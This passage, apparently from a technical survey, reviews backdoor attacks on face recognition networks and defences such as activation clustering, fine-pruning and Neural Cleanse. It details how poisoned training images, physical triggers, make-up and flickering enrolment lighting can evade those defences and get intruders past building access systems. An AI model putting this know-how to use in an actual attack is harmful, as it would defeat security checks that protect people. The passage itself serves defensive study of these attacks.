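Both methods assume that, in a backdoored network, the clean and poisoned images of the target class form separate groups of activations, while every other class forms only one. Researchers call this assumption latent separability. In 2018 the inventors of both methods thought attackers would find it hard to get around. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way to do so, because an attacker who does not control training would have to produce images that resemble the target in the activations of a network he has never seen. They added that the question needed more work.

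Within a year, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provided a counterexample, an attack whose poisoned images keep a plausible label and show no trigger. The team tested Spectral Signatures with the poisoned class already identified, which gave the defence an advantage. The class held 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the team used a threshold that should flag about 135. Picking 135 at random would catch about 17 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the method caught none. This suggests that the poisoned images lay closer to the centre than many clean ones.

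Faint triggers can also make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. Guo and colleagues give the example of a trigger that changes a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images, which leaves the poisoned images poorly separated.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of image sets with and without backdoor samples overlapped, and many clean sets were among the highest scorers. The backdoors were weaknesses already present in normally trained networks, so the overlap is weak evidence about planted triggers. But the high scores of clean sets are a problem for any fixed threshold, including the range of 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggested.

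Defenders had some success in reply. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) discusses an attack whose trigger works only on images from certain classes, which reduces the separation between poisoned and clean images. The researchers who described that attack showed that a better cluster analysis could still separate its poisoned images perfectly. Two newer detectors, SCAn and SPECTRE, reportedly found nearly all the poisoned images with very few false alarms. Other attacks suppressed the separation, but they required control over training.

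Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only tamper with some of the training images could also keep clean and poisoned images from separating. They first confirmed that the two separate under a wide range of existing attacks. They suggested that this may happen because the network learns such a strong response to the trigger that it outweighs everything else in the image, or because it learns the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary images.

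The attack by Qi and colleagues works against both. Some of the planted images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network must also use the rest of the image to fit the data. This brings the activations of poisoned and clean images closer together. The planted triggers are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. Chen and colleagues had already used faint triggers in training and full-strength ones afterwards, but their aim was to escape human reviewers. Qi and colleagues report that their attacks got past existing defences of this family on standard image benchmarks and still had high success rates. They did not test the attacks on face recognition systems.

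Outlier detection still works against many attackers who take no precautions against it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, because detecting poisoned samples is otherwise not a well-defined problem. Outlier detection assumes that poisoned samples can be separated from clean ones, which is reasonable if the attacker is careless, but a company that finds no outliers can't rule out a careful attacker.

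### An API customer's own photographs

Both methods need the training images and the activations that the trained network produces for them, and a customer with only API access has neither. The methods look for differences inside the network between images that receive the same answer. The probabilities from a closed-set system are a poor substitute for activations, because the system can return the target's name with a confidence close to 1 for both a genuine photograph of the target and a successful poisoned image.

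Embeddings seem more promising, since they come from a late layer of the network. A customer whose provider returns them could submit his own photographs, compute the main direction of variation and run k-means. But his photographs are not the training images. Suppose he uploads 200 photographs of one employee, none of which shows the trigger. The poisoned share ε is then zero, and the formula for the covariance reduces to

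Σ_F = Σ_D

The term that pointed towards the poison has disappeared, so the top singular vector now describes ordinary variation, perhaps between frontal and side views. K-means still returns two clusters, but they might separate indoor from outdoor photographs. Both results would look much the same whether the provider had trained on 57 poisoned images of that employee or on none.

The customer could create a poisoned group only by guessing the trigger and submitting photographs that show it. If he guessed correctly in a closed-set system, the wrong name in the answer would reveal the backdoor without any clustering.

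White-box access does not solve the problem either, unless the seller of the network also hands over the training images.

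## Using clean reference data to retrain, prune or reconstruct the trigger

A company that buys a finished network seldom gets the images its maker trained on, but it can collect clean reference data of its own. A defender can put such images to several uses. If she trains the network herself, she can train most of its layers on clean images before she lets the untrusted ones in. If somebody else has already trained it, she can continue the training on clean images, which researchers call fine-tuning. She can also use the images to choose neurons to remove, or to search for a pattern that makes the network mistake every face for the same person. Each use also requires some access to the network:

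| Use of the clean images | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Training the early layers before the poison arrives | Control over training |
| Fine-tuning a finished network | Gradients, and weights she can change |
| Pruning neurons | Activations, and weights she can change |
| Reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse | Gradients |
| Measuring accuracy | The network's answers |

### Clean layers under a poisoned last layer

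The third defence Chen and colleagues tried against their own attack was to start from clean layers. They took VGG-Face, a 38-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities, and assumed that those photographs contained no poison. They kept the first 37 layers fixed. Because the YouTube data contains different people, they replaced the last layer and trained the new one on the poisoned YouTube images for 50 passes.

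The fixed layers turn an image x into a list of features g(x). The last layer then gives each person c the score

s_c(x) = w_c · g(x) + b_c

and the network chooses the person with the highest score. The poisoned images could change only the numbers w_c and b_c, and had no influence on the features themselves.

The backdoors still formed. The table compares the results with those for DeepID, the smaller network in the team's main experiments. Each cell gives the number of poisoned samples and the attack success rate.

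| Attack | DeepID, all layers trained on poisoned data | VGG-Face, only the last layer trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of one photograph | 5 samples: 100% | 5 samples: 100% |
| Cartoon cat blended over the whole image | 230 samples: 95.70% | 1,154 samples: 92.70% |
| Random pattern blended over the whole image | 115 samples: 97.43% | 11 samples: 99.86% |
| Purple sunglasses | 57 samples: about 90% | 230 samples: 93.13% |
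| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 samples: above 90% | 1,154 samples: 95.12% |

The clean layers made the sunglasses attacks and the cartoon attack harder, but the random pattern needed fewer samples. Results with real glasses were similar for the two networks. One volunteer reached 100% success in the reading glasses after 20 poisoned samples, although 200 had not been enough on DeepID. Chen and colleagues concluded that clean reference data helped somewhat in certain cases, but not against physical triggers.

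The formula for the scores suggests why a single layer is enough. Suppose sunglasses shift the features of any face by roughly the same vector d. Putting them on adds w_t · d to the score of the target identity t, and training can make this term large by turning w_t towards d. Clean layers would stop the attack only if the trigger did not affect their output, which is unlikely for sunglasses when the layers are trained to distinguish faces. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would fit the gap between the two blended patterns, since the same layers might respond strongly to one and weakly to the other.

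The comparison does not isolate the effect of the clean data. VGG-Face has far more layers than DeepID, takes larger images (224 × 224 pixels against 47 × 55), and is more accurate on ordinary test faces (99.56% against 97.83%). Any of these differences could change how easily a backdoor forms. A fairer test would also train the whole of VGG-Face on the poisoned images, but the paper reports no such run.

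Where the clean layers made the attack harder, they might help a defender who counts images per identity. An average target would have roughly three and a half times the normal number of images with 1,154 poisoned samples, but only about one and a half times with 230.

This experiment does not show whether clean images can repair a network that already has a backdoor, because the network was trained on clean images first and poisoned ones last. A company that has bought a backdoored network can only train it on clean images after the poisoning. It would also use different photographs, since the experiment's clean images showed celebrities and the company would have images of the people on its list, possibly including the target.

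Wenger and colleagues also trained on clean data first, and their poisoned photographs could change only the last two layers. Their high attack success rates with real objects are further evidence that clean early layers do not keep a backdoor out. Like the earlier evidence, though, these rates do not show whether a backdoored model can be repaired.

### Pruning neurons that clean faces leave idle

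The simplest repair is to keep training the backdoored network on clean images. The difficulty is that clean images may barely affect the weights that carry the backdoor. Suppose that one neuron, k, responds to the glasses, and call its activation for an image a_k(x). For a weight w that leads out of this neuron, the gradient is

∂L/∂w = a_k(x) · e

where e is the error signal from the next layer. If nobody in the clean photographs wears the glasses, a_k(x) is close to zero and so is the gradient. Fine-tuning then leaves the weight about where the attacker's images put it.

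Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made use of these idle neurons in a method they called fine-pruning, which they published in 2018. The defender feeds n clean images through the network and computes the average activation of each neuron in a late layer:

ā_k = (1/n) Σ a_k(xᵢ)

She removes the neuron with the lowest average output by fixing that output at zero, then measures accuracy on clean images again. She repeats this with the next lowest neuron until accuracy has fallen by more than she is willing to accept. Neurons that respond mainly to the trigger should be among the first removed, because clean faces barely activate them.

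Finally, she fine-tunes the remaining network on the clean images, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning also counters an attacker who expects pruning and has moved the backdoor into neurons that ordinary faces use. Because clean images activate those neurons, their gradients are no longer close to zero and fine-tuning can change their weights. In the inventors' tests, which included a face network with a sunglasses trigger, fine-pruning in some cases reduced the attack success rate to 0% with only a 0.4% drop in clean accuracy.

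Fine-pruning depends on the trigger using neurons that are inactive on clean faces. Sun and colleagues use a make-up trigger that alters the skin, lips and eyes, which appear in every photograph, so the neurons that respond to it are probably active on clean faces too. They report that fine-pruning could not remove the backdoor without making the network worse at recognising ordinary faces, but they show this in a plot and do not give the accuracy at each stage.

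They also tried CLP, a pruning method that needs no images. It uses the network's weights to find channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) that can amplify small changes in their input unusually strongly, and removes them. CLP suppressed the make-up backdoor, but it damaged recognition of ordinary faces so severely that a company could not have kept using the network.

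Sun and colleagues gave their attacker more influence than the insider in Chen and colleagues' badge system. Their attacker can query the network while it trains, and periodically replaces the poisoned images with ones that suit it better. It is an open question how well fine-pruning would work against a make-up trigger from an attacker who can plant images only once.

Unlike fine-pruning, which removes the least active neurons, the pruning method that Li and colleagues tested removes highly active ones. Their trigger is a pattern of coloured or monochrome stripes, which they produce with a flickering LED lamp. The method, from a different team, is based on the finding that images with a trigger can cause unusually high activations in the last convolutional layer. The defender uses clean images to find the normal maximum activation, sets a threshold from it and removes neurons that exceed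 the threshold.

With the threshold at the clean maximum, the attack success rate stayed high. Lowering the threshold weakened both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Li and colleagues found the best compromise at 40% of the clean maximum, where the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time with monochrome stripes and about 80% with coloured ones. Without any defence, the rates were 76.6% and 88.6%, so pruning barely affected the monochrome attack. We cannot infer from this how fine-pruning would have done, because that method chooses different neurons and also retrains the network.

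Wenger and colleagues left fine-pruning out of their tests with real objects because it requires the trainer to keep a trusted set of clean images, which they judged incompatible with their setting. They did test Neural Cleanse, which also needs clean images.

### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

Neural Cleanse tries to find out whether a network has a backdoor, who the target is and roughly what the trigger looks like. It assumes that making a clean network mistake everybody for one particular employee takes a large change to the images. If the network has a backdoor for that employee, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

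The defender describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which determines where the pattern goes and how opaque it is. Each entry of the mask lies between 0, which leaves the pixel as it was, and 1, which replaces it completely. Applied to a clean photograph x, they give the altered photograph

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a suspected target t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

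Σ L(f(A(x, m, Δ)), t) + λ Σ |mᵢ|

The first sum runs over the clean photographs and is small when the network identifies the altered faces as t. The second adds up the entries of the mask, which penalises large triggers, and λ sets the balance between the two. The defender starts from a random mask and pattern, computes how the total would change with each entry, moves all the entries a little in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats. Neural Cleanse in this form needs white-box access because these steps use gradients that run back through the whole network to the input.

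The defender does not know the target, so she runs the search once for every person on the list. For Chen and colleagues' data this means 1,283 searches. Each ends with a mask of some size s_t, and she then checks whether one person's mask is much smaller than the rest. She takes the median size M and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly score of a person whose mask is smaller than the median is

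(M − s_t) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

In an invented example, nine people need masks of size 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105, 108 and 110, and a tenth needs only 40. The median is 101 and the MAD is 5, so the tenth person scores about 8.2 and stands out. If the backdoor required a mask of size 92 instead, the score would be about 1.2 and the defender would see nothing unusual. The method can therefore miss a target even when the search has found a working trigger, if that trigger is not much smaller than the others.

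Once the defender has reconstructed a suspected trigger, she can try to patch the network by stamping the trigger on clean photographs, labelling them with the correct names and training the network on them so that it learns to disregard the pattern. This addresses the weakness of plain fine-tuning, because the stamped photographs activate the neurons that respond to the trigger.

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse in 2019 and tested it on four backdoored face recognition networks, the largest with 2,622 identities. The triggers were digital squares and a watermark, in the same place on every image. Neural Cleanse flagged all four networks and none of the clean ones, and patching brought the attack success rates below 7%.

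### Real objects and coloured light

Wenger and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on their networks with real objects as triggers. For each object, the table shows how many of the ten networks Neural Cleanse flagged.

| Trigger | Networks flagged, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 6 |
| White tape | 3 |
| Sunglasses | 1 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 |
| Bandana | 0 |

In total, the method detected 10 of the 60 backdoored networks. For the tattoos, the sunglasses and the bandana, the anomaly scores often fell well below the threshold of 2, so lowering it slightly would not have helped much. Wenger and colleagues do not report how often the method flagged clean networks in this setting, so the single detection for sunglasses could be a false alarm.

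The size of the object explains at most part of Neural Cleanse's failure. A bandana covers much of the face, which makes it hard to detect by looking for small masks, but the tattoos are small and Neural Cleanse missed them every time. It may also have failed because it assumes one fixed pattern in one fixed place. A tattoo moves and changes shape when the wearer turns his head, so a single mask and pattern may capture it poorly. The small number of people may also have mattered, since the median and the MAD came from only ten masks.

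Li and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct triggers from networks trained on PubFig, a dataset of public figures, and then used those triggers to patch the networks. They tested this only on closed-set identification, because the method needs a list of identities to search through.

| Trigger | Attack success before patching | Attack success after patching | Accuracy on other people before | Accuracy on other people after |
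|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monochrome stripes | 76.6% | 53.0% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Coloured stripes | 88.6% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 93.9% |

Patching hardly harmed ordinary recognition, but an intruder under the coloured light would still succeed about four times in five. The reconstructed triggers looked quite different from the stripes, so training on them made the network ignore a pattern the attacker was not using. This may be why so much of the backdoor survived. But the drop of more than 20 points for the monochrome stripes suggests that the network processed the reconstructed triggers and the stripes in partly similar ways.

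### Facial expressions, filters and make-up

A trigger object can be taken off at a checkpoint. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) instead trained eight networks, each recognising ten people, to respond to changes in the face itself. Four used filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app, that make a person look older or younger or add make-up or a smile. The other four used natural expressions: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth.

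Neural Cleanse identified the right target in only one of the eight networks, the one with arched eyebrows. Random guessing among ten people would get 0.8 of the eight right on average, so this is no better than chance. The reconstructed patterns looked like noise. In seven networks, the true target's pattern worked at most 10% of the time. For narrowed eyes it worked half the time, not much less often than the expression itself, which suggests that the search had found a useful pattern but the comparison of mask sizes then selected the wrong person.

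Half of this test was outside the scope of Neural Cleanse, which looks for a pattern that works on everybody, because the filter backdoors work only on photographs of one particular person. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The filters were also very large triggers by the standards of Neural Cleanse, changing 77% to 88% of the image. They report that the largest trigger its inventors detected covered 39%, on simple pictures of handwritten digits, and that the developers of a rival detector found that Neural Cleanse performed poorly above 6%.

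Sarkar and colleagues also tested a repair method called NNoculation. Its first stage adds random noise to some of the clean images and retrains the network on both the noisy and clean images. The noise should disturb the neurons that carry the backdoor, so that retraining can change them without the defender knowing the trigger. The second stage compares the old and new networks on incoming images, treats images on which they disagree as possible attacks, and uses those images to learn the trigger. The team proceeded to the second stage only if the first reduced attack success below 10% and kept accuracy within 5 points, and no network met both conditions.

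The ranges in the table cover two poisoning rates before the repair and three noise levels after it.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural smile | 70–90% | 70–90% | 94% | 90–94% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40–70% | 10–20% | 86–87% | 78–82% |
| Narrowed eyes | 60–70% | 20% | 94–96% | 92–95% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30–80% | 50% | 96% | 92–94% |
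| Old-age filter | 70–85% | 0–20% | 90–94% | 61–69% |
| Young-age filter | 67–95% | 0–42% | 93–94% | 66–76% |
| Make-up filter | 58–68% | 37–53% | 93% | 72–77% |
| Smile filter | 82–89% | 16–42% | 90–91% | 64–78% |

Retraining weakened the filter backdoors but severely reduced the networks' accuracy. The old-age filter stopped working completely at one noise level, where clean accuracy was only 61%. Retraining worked better when the trigger was narrowed eyes, reducing attack success to 20% with little or no loss of accuracy. Sarkar and colleagues count this as a failure under their 10% rule, although a building owner might well prefer the repaired network. They had only ten test photographs with natural expressions for each network, so 20% is two photographs, and a single photograph decides whether a network passes.

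Two other defences in the paper work on the photograph presented to the system. STRIP blends an incoming image with several clean ones, and if the network gives the same name for all the blends, the image probably contains a trigger. With a threshold that rejects 1% of genuine images, STRIP caught none of the images with a filter trigger and at most 30% of those with an expression trigger. Sun and colleagues likewise found no STRIP threshold that separated their make-up images from ordinary ones. The other defence adds noise to several copies of the incoming image and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. It restored the right name for every image with the young-age filter, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 54%.

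Sarkar and colleagues even gave the triggered images to the defence, Activation Clustering, which tries to separate them from genuine ones by their activations. It identified 60% of the open-mouth images and 68% of those with the smile filter, but no more than 10% for any other trigger. This extends the earlier negative results with real objects to triggers that involve no object, again on networks with only ten identities.

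### Naming the object instead of drawing it

A defender may not need an image of the trigger if she knows what object it is. If she learned that a network reacts to green sunglasses, for example, she could forbid them at the door or retrain the network on photographs of people wearing them. Raj and colleagues developed a method to identify the trigger object in a backdoored face network. The method's five best guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

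This list is more useful than a patch of noise, but it omitted the right object in about a quarter of cases. The score also covers only backdoored networks, so it does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean one. A defender given a five-item list for a clean network would look for a trigger that does not exist.

Experiments by Wenger and colleagues suggest that a defender may not need to identify the trigger object exactly. They photographed their volunteers with 26 common accessories, such as masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and ran the photographs through the backdoored networks. More than half of the accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and a defender who wrongly suspected a headband would still have found it.

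Using sunglasses as the trigger produced a narrower backdoor. The 26 accessories set it off about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. The team traced this to the three volunteers who wore eyeglasses, whose clean photographs had taught the network that glasses alone do not identify the target. When the team removed those three people from the training data and retrained the network, all 15 pairs triggered the backdoor every time.

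An attacker can exploit the same effect. When the team added training photographs of people in five other bandanas, labelled with their correct names, false alarms from similar accessories fell sharply but did not disappear. A network trained this way would respond to fewer objects resembling the real trigger, so the defender would have to identify the trigger more precisely.

### Clean photographs sent to an API

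A customer with only API access cannot run any of these repairs, even with as many clean photographs as the network's owner. He cannot fine-tune or prune the network without its weights, and the API does not return the gradients that Neural Cleanse uses to search for a trigger.

A defender with only API access can test the system on his own clean photographs, but this measures only clean accuracy, which a well-made backdoor preserves. In Chen and colleagues' test with VGG-Face, none of the attacks affected clean accuracy. Even their most damaging blended attack on DeepID, which used 1,154 samples blended with a cartoon image, left accuracy at 95.59%, about two points below the clean network's.

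Cruder backdoors can noticeably reduce accuracy on clean photographs. In DenseNet, one of the network designs Wenger and colleagues tested, the dot stickers lowered it from 100% to 90% and the earrings to 63%. When the network trained with the earrings misidentified a clean photograph, it tended to label it as the target. The team attributed this to the network having learned to associate the target with facial features in the poisoned photographs instead of the earrings.

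A customer with correctly labelled photographs could notice that one person's name turned up in most of the errors. But he has no clean copy of the network for comparison, and 90% accuracy may just look like a mediocre product. The sunglasses, which worked far better as a trigger, left the same DenseNet's accuracy at 99%.

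## Face verification and enrolment, where there are no class labels

Defences that count labels, cluster activations or reconstruct triggers all go through a list of identities. The maker of a face verification system has such a list during training, but the finished product does not contain it. Customers enrol people whose photographs the maker never had, a setting researchers call open-set recognition. Li and colleagues chose verification for their tests with real phones because, to their knowledge, most commercial face systems mainly support it.

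### What disappears with the last layer

Engineers call the network that turns a face into an embedding a feature extractor. Its maker often trains it as a classifier with a harder task. Each person j in the training set has a centre, and θ_j is the angle between an image's embedding and that centre. For an image of person y, a common method called ArcFace computes the loss

L = −log( exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) / [ exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θ_j) ] )

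where the sum runs over everyone else in the training set and s is a fixed scale. The margin m counts the image as farther from its own centre than it really is. To compensate, training has to pull each person's embeddings closer together, which leaves wider gaps between people. The maker then removes the centres and ships only the part that computes embeddings.

The maker of the extractor can still count the images of each training identity or cluster their activations. A company that buys the extractor can't do either, and it can't use the people it enrols in place of the training identities, because their photographs had no effect on the weights.

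Neural Cleanse needs the list of class labels both to choose a target for each search and to compare mask sizes. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, points out that such methods need a classification layer and so do not suit open-set systems, at least as their inventors describe them. In his table of eleven detection methods, he marks only one, which he helped to develop, as evaluated on open-set recognition.

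A buyer with white-box access could try to adapt the search by replacing the target label with the stored embedding of an enrolled person. She would have to repeat it for everyone enrolled, and would miss a backdoor whose target has not enrolled yet. Alternatively, she could look for a pattern that makes different faces match each other, but such patterns also exist for clean extractors. In their survey *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested FIBA, a face-mask pattern designed to confuse unpoisoned extractors. When they edited the pattern into existing photographs of different people, a clean extractor matched 97.1% of the pairs. The buyer would therefore have to decide whether her pattern was suspiciously small, without patterns for other identities to compare it with. Both searches are only sketches of what a defender might try.

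### Backdoors in the embeddings

In a one-to-one backdoor, the system matches one particular impostor to one particular victim when the impostor shows the trigger. An all-to-one backdoor needs an accomplice who enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it later matches the accomplice. A master-face backdoor would need no accomplice, because its trigger would match many people who had enrolled normally.

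The all-to-one attack works if training moves every face with the trigger into the same small region of the embedding space. The accomplice's stored embedding and the intruder's embedding then both fall in that region, provided each person wore the trigger. The target identity in the training set need not be anyone who uses the system.

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoor attacks designed for closed-set identification worked in simple classification tasks but performed poorly in open-set recognition. They proposed a new loss function for planting open-set backdoors and tested it with physical and digital triggers on two large datasets. Dane's earlier bachelor thesis on the method (2023) describes a loss with one part that preserves normal behaviour when the trigger is absent and another that produces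 the malicious behaviour when it is present. The attacker has to control the training to use such a loss. It remained unclear whether an insider who could only add training images could plant the same kind of backdoor.

Le Roux and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a face feature extractor. They trained five extractor designs with margin losses, then continued the training for 70 passes on poisoned data. In the main attack, they added a trigger to a random 5% of the images and labelled them all as one target identity. One trigger was a patch of 15 × 15 pixels in the corner of a 112 × 112 face image, less than 2% of its area. Another was a pattern of sine-wave stripes across the whole face.

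The team measured attack success by putting the trigger on the faces of two different people and counting how often the extractor matched them. The success rate was at or close to 100%. Two of the backdoored extractors failed to train properly, but the others recognised ordinary faces about as well as clean extractors did. These results do not necessarily contradict those of Voth and colleagues, whose negative finding concerns attacks built for classifiers.

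The team then lowered the share of poisoned images for one extractor, using the small patch. Attack success was still at least 99.5% on all seven test sets when the share was 0.05%, but at most 4.2% when it was 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to training in batches, here of 1,024 images. At 0.05%, a poisoned image appears in roughly every second batch, but at 0.01% only in every tenth, and the network seems to forget the trigger in between.

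Master-face backdoors worked much less well, with success rates of at most 15.2%. The practical attacks therefore still require an accomplice to enrol with the trigger, and somebody supervising enrolment might notice.

An attacker who can edit the weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning any images. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes backdoors that make an extractor err only on chosen people, whose own faces act as the trigger. One made the extractor classify photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. Accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05% in most cases. Inspecting the training set would not reveal such a backdoor, and a customer could find it through queries only if he happened to submit photographs of the chosen people.

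### Backdoors elsewhere in the pipeline

The extractor is one of several networks in a typical system. A detector finds the face and marks points such as the eyes. Alignment software uses these points to rotate and crop the face, and an anti-spoofing model checks that the face is a live person's and not a printed photograph or an image on a screen. The extractor then computes an embedding.

Le Roux and colleagues planted a backdoor in one network at a time and tested 20 combinations of networks. They define the survival rate of an attack as

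survival rate = share of faces detected × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched

where each share counts only the faces that have passed the earlier steps. The table gives results for one combination.

| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Accepted as live | Pairs matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced facial points | Stripes | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, invented faces | Striped square | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
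| Anti-spoofing model | Stripes | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Anti-spoofing model | Small patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Extractor | Stripes | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None | FIBA mask | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The most successful attack left the extractor untouched. Its trigger made the detector place the facial points as if the face had been rotated by 30 degrees. The alignment software then distorted the image, and the clean extractor produced similar embeddings for different people. In the second row, the detector mistakes a striped square for a face. If an accomplice enrols with the square and an intruder shows the same square, the extractor compares two nearly identical pictures. A buyer who inspected only the extractor's weights would find nothing wrong in either case.

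The table also helps separate planted behaviour from weaknesses that clean networks already have. When the backdoor was in the anti-spoofing model, the clean extractor still matched 89.6% of the pairs with stripes. The backdoored extractor matched 95.3%, so poisoning added little. For the small patch, the share rose from 2.9% with the clean extractor to 97.8% with the backdoored one. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests used different photographs and somewhat different patch sizes.

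The survival rates are better suited to comparing attacks with each other and are not a reliable guide to commercial products. In the same results, the clean anti-spoofing model rejects 96% of ordinary live faces, which would make the system unusable if the figure is correct.

The team also tested a real object, a beige sticky note held up to the camera. They photographed it 20 times to make the poisoned samples, and the backdoor worked every time on edited images. They then photographed ten people with the note over two days. About 70% of attacks succeeded when both photographs came from the same day, but only about 20% when they came from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The lower figure is more relevant to a building where an accomplice enrols weeks before the intruder arrives. The attack also failed if a hand covered two sides of the note or the note had a large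 circle drawn on it.

### Capping and pruning training identities

Because the attack failed at low poisoning rates, Le Roux and colleagues recommend training extractors on large datasets with many identities and limiting the number of images per identity. If a training set has 5 million images and the limit is 500 per person, an attacker who puts all the poisoned samples under one identity can plant at most 500, or 0.01%, the rate at which the attack failed in their test. Unlike the label count that Chen and colleagues considered, the limit works even if the defender can't tell clean identities from poisoned ones.

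They also tested a defence called Early Identity Pruning, based on their observation that a network trained from scratch usually learns to match faces with a trigger faster than it learns ordinary identities. The defence tracks how accurately the network recognises each training identity and removes the best-recognised one from the dataset every 500 batches until ten are gone. In tests on five extractor designs, attack success had fallen to zero by batch 3,000. At least nine of the ten removed identities are innocent, but the dataset contains thousands, and the finished extractors performed as well as normally trained ones.

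Both measures depend on the poison being concentrated in one identity, but one of the team's own attacks spreads it out. To train the master-face backdoors, they added the trigger to random images and shuffled those images' labels. The resulting extractors were poor at matching a triggered face to ordinary ones, but they matched 95.5% to 100% of pairs in which both faces had the trigger. A likely reason is that random labels teach the network to ignore the face whenever the trigger is present, so all triggered faces get similar embeddings. In the full pipeline, one extractor's match rate for such pairs fell to 2.4% with the small patch and 61.4% with the mask. A limit per identity barely restricts this attack, and the pruning has no single poisoned identity to remove.

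Only the trainer can apply either measure. An API customer could ask the provider whether it limits the images per person, but cannot check the answer.

### Marking the enrolment photograph with light

Li and colleagues attacked verification without touching the training data or the network. In the room where the victim will enrol, their attacker replaces the lamp with an LED that flickers hundreds of times a second. People cannot see flicker much faster than 70 times a second, but many phone cameras read the sensor one line at a time, so some lines record the lamp while it is on and others while it is off. This puts stripes across the face in the photograph, and flickering red, green and blue LEDs separately makes the stripes coloured.

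The system stores the embedding of the striped photograph. Later, the attacker stands under a similar lamp, and the system accepts him if

D( f(x_v + Δ), f(x_a + Δ) ) ≤ τ

where x_v and x_a are the faces of victim and attacker, Δ is the stripe pattern and τ is the usual threshold. Both embeddings contain the effect of the same stripes, which can bring them close enough to match. The stripes must not be so strong that the system can't find a face. Li and colleagues chose the flicker rates with an automatic search on SphereFace, an openly available extractor, keeping settings that produced matches and still let a detector find the faces. The search needed only yes-or-no answers from the extractor.

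They simulated the stripes on pairs of photographs from a public dataset and allowed three attempts per attack. They also tested the settings found on SphereFace against two commercial services, Baidu and Clarifai.

| System | Attack success, monochrome stripes | Attack success, coloured stripes | Victim accepted in normal light after enrolling under coloured stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 34.1% | 81.7% | 91.7% |
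| Baidu | 16.8% | 88.1% | 92.3% |
| Clarifai | 65.3% | 85.2% | 84.4% |

At a false-match rate of 0.1%, three ordinary attempts without stripes would succeed at most about 0.3% of the time. Victims could usually still log in under normal light and would have little reason to enrol again.

With real lamps and phones, the attack succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time. The five volunteers formed only ten pairs, so these rates represent one to four successful pairs, too few for a precise estimate. Without the stripes, the phones never confused two volunteers. Li and colleagues suggest that camera noise and differences in lighting weakened the attack, and that automatic exposure can change the stripes between two photographs. In one setup, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with the lamp a metre from the phone and failed at a metre and a half.

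An office may produce such stripes by accident. In simulation, the attack still had relatively high success rates when the lights flickered 50 or 60 times a second, the frequencies of mains electricity. Rejecting every striped photograph is therefore awkward, and software that removes the stripes weakens the attack without stopping it.

### Whether this is a backdoor

In this verification attack, enrolling the victim does not change the extractor's weights, so a defender with full white-box access could inspect every weight and find no trace of the attack. For closed-set identification, however, Li and colleagues retrained the network on the striped photographs, which did change its weights.

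There is some reason to call the verification attack an adversarial example, meaning an input designed to exploit a weakness in a clean network, rather than a backdoor. If two people photographed under the lamp match each other, they do so whether or not either has enrolled. Le Roux and colleagues use the term "enrollment-stage adversarial examples" for the FIBA mask, which works similarly.

But a recognition system includes enrolment records as well as a network. The attacker can log in as the victim only after she enrols under the lamp, and only with the trigger. Ordinary tests show nothing unusual. For the building's owner, this is a backdoor in the system, stored in the victim's enrolment record. Deleting the record and enrolling her again under safe lighting removes the backdoor, but replacing the network might not, if the operator computes new embeddings from the same striped photographs.

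API customers cannot check the provider's training data, but they can help defend the system at enrolment because they often control the room where it happens. They can choose the lamp, inspect each photograph, and refuse to enrol anyone holding a possible trigger, such as a sticky note. They have to inspect the photographs at the time or keep them for later. If they keep only the face vectors, as in Rekognition's searchable collections, nobody can check the photographs afterwards for triggers such as stripes.

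### Templates that update themselves

Some systems change the stored embedding, or template, after enrolment, so that they keep recognising a user who ages or grows a beard. A simple rule mixes each accepted embedding e into the template t:

new t = (1 − w) · t + w · e

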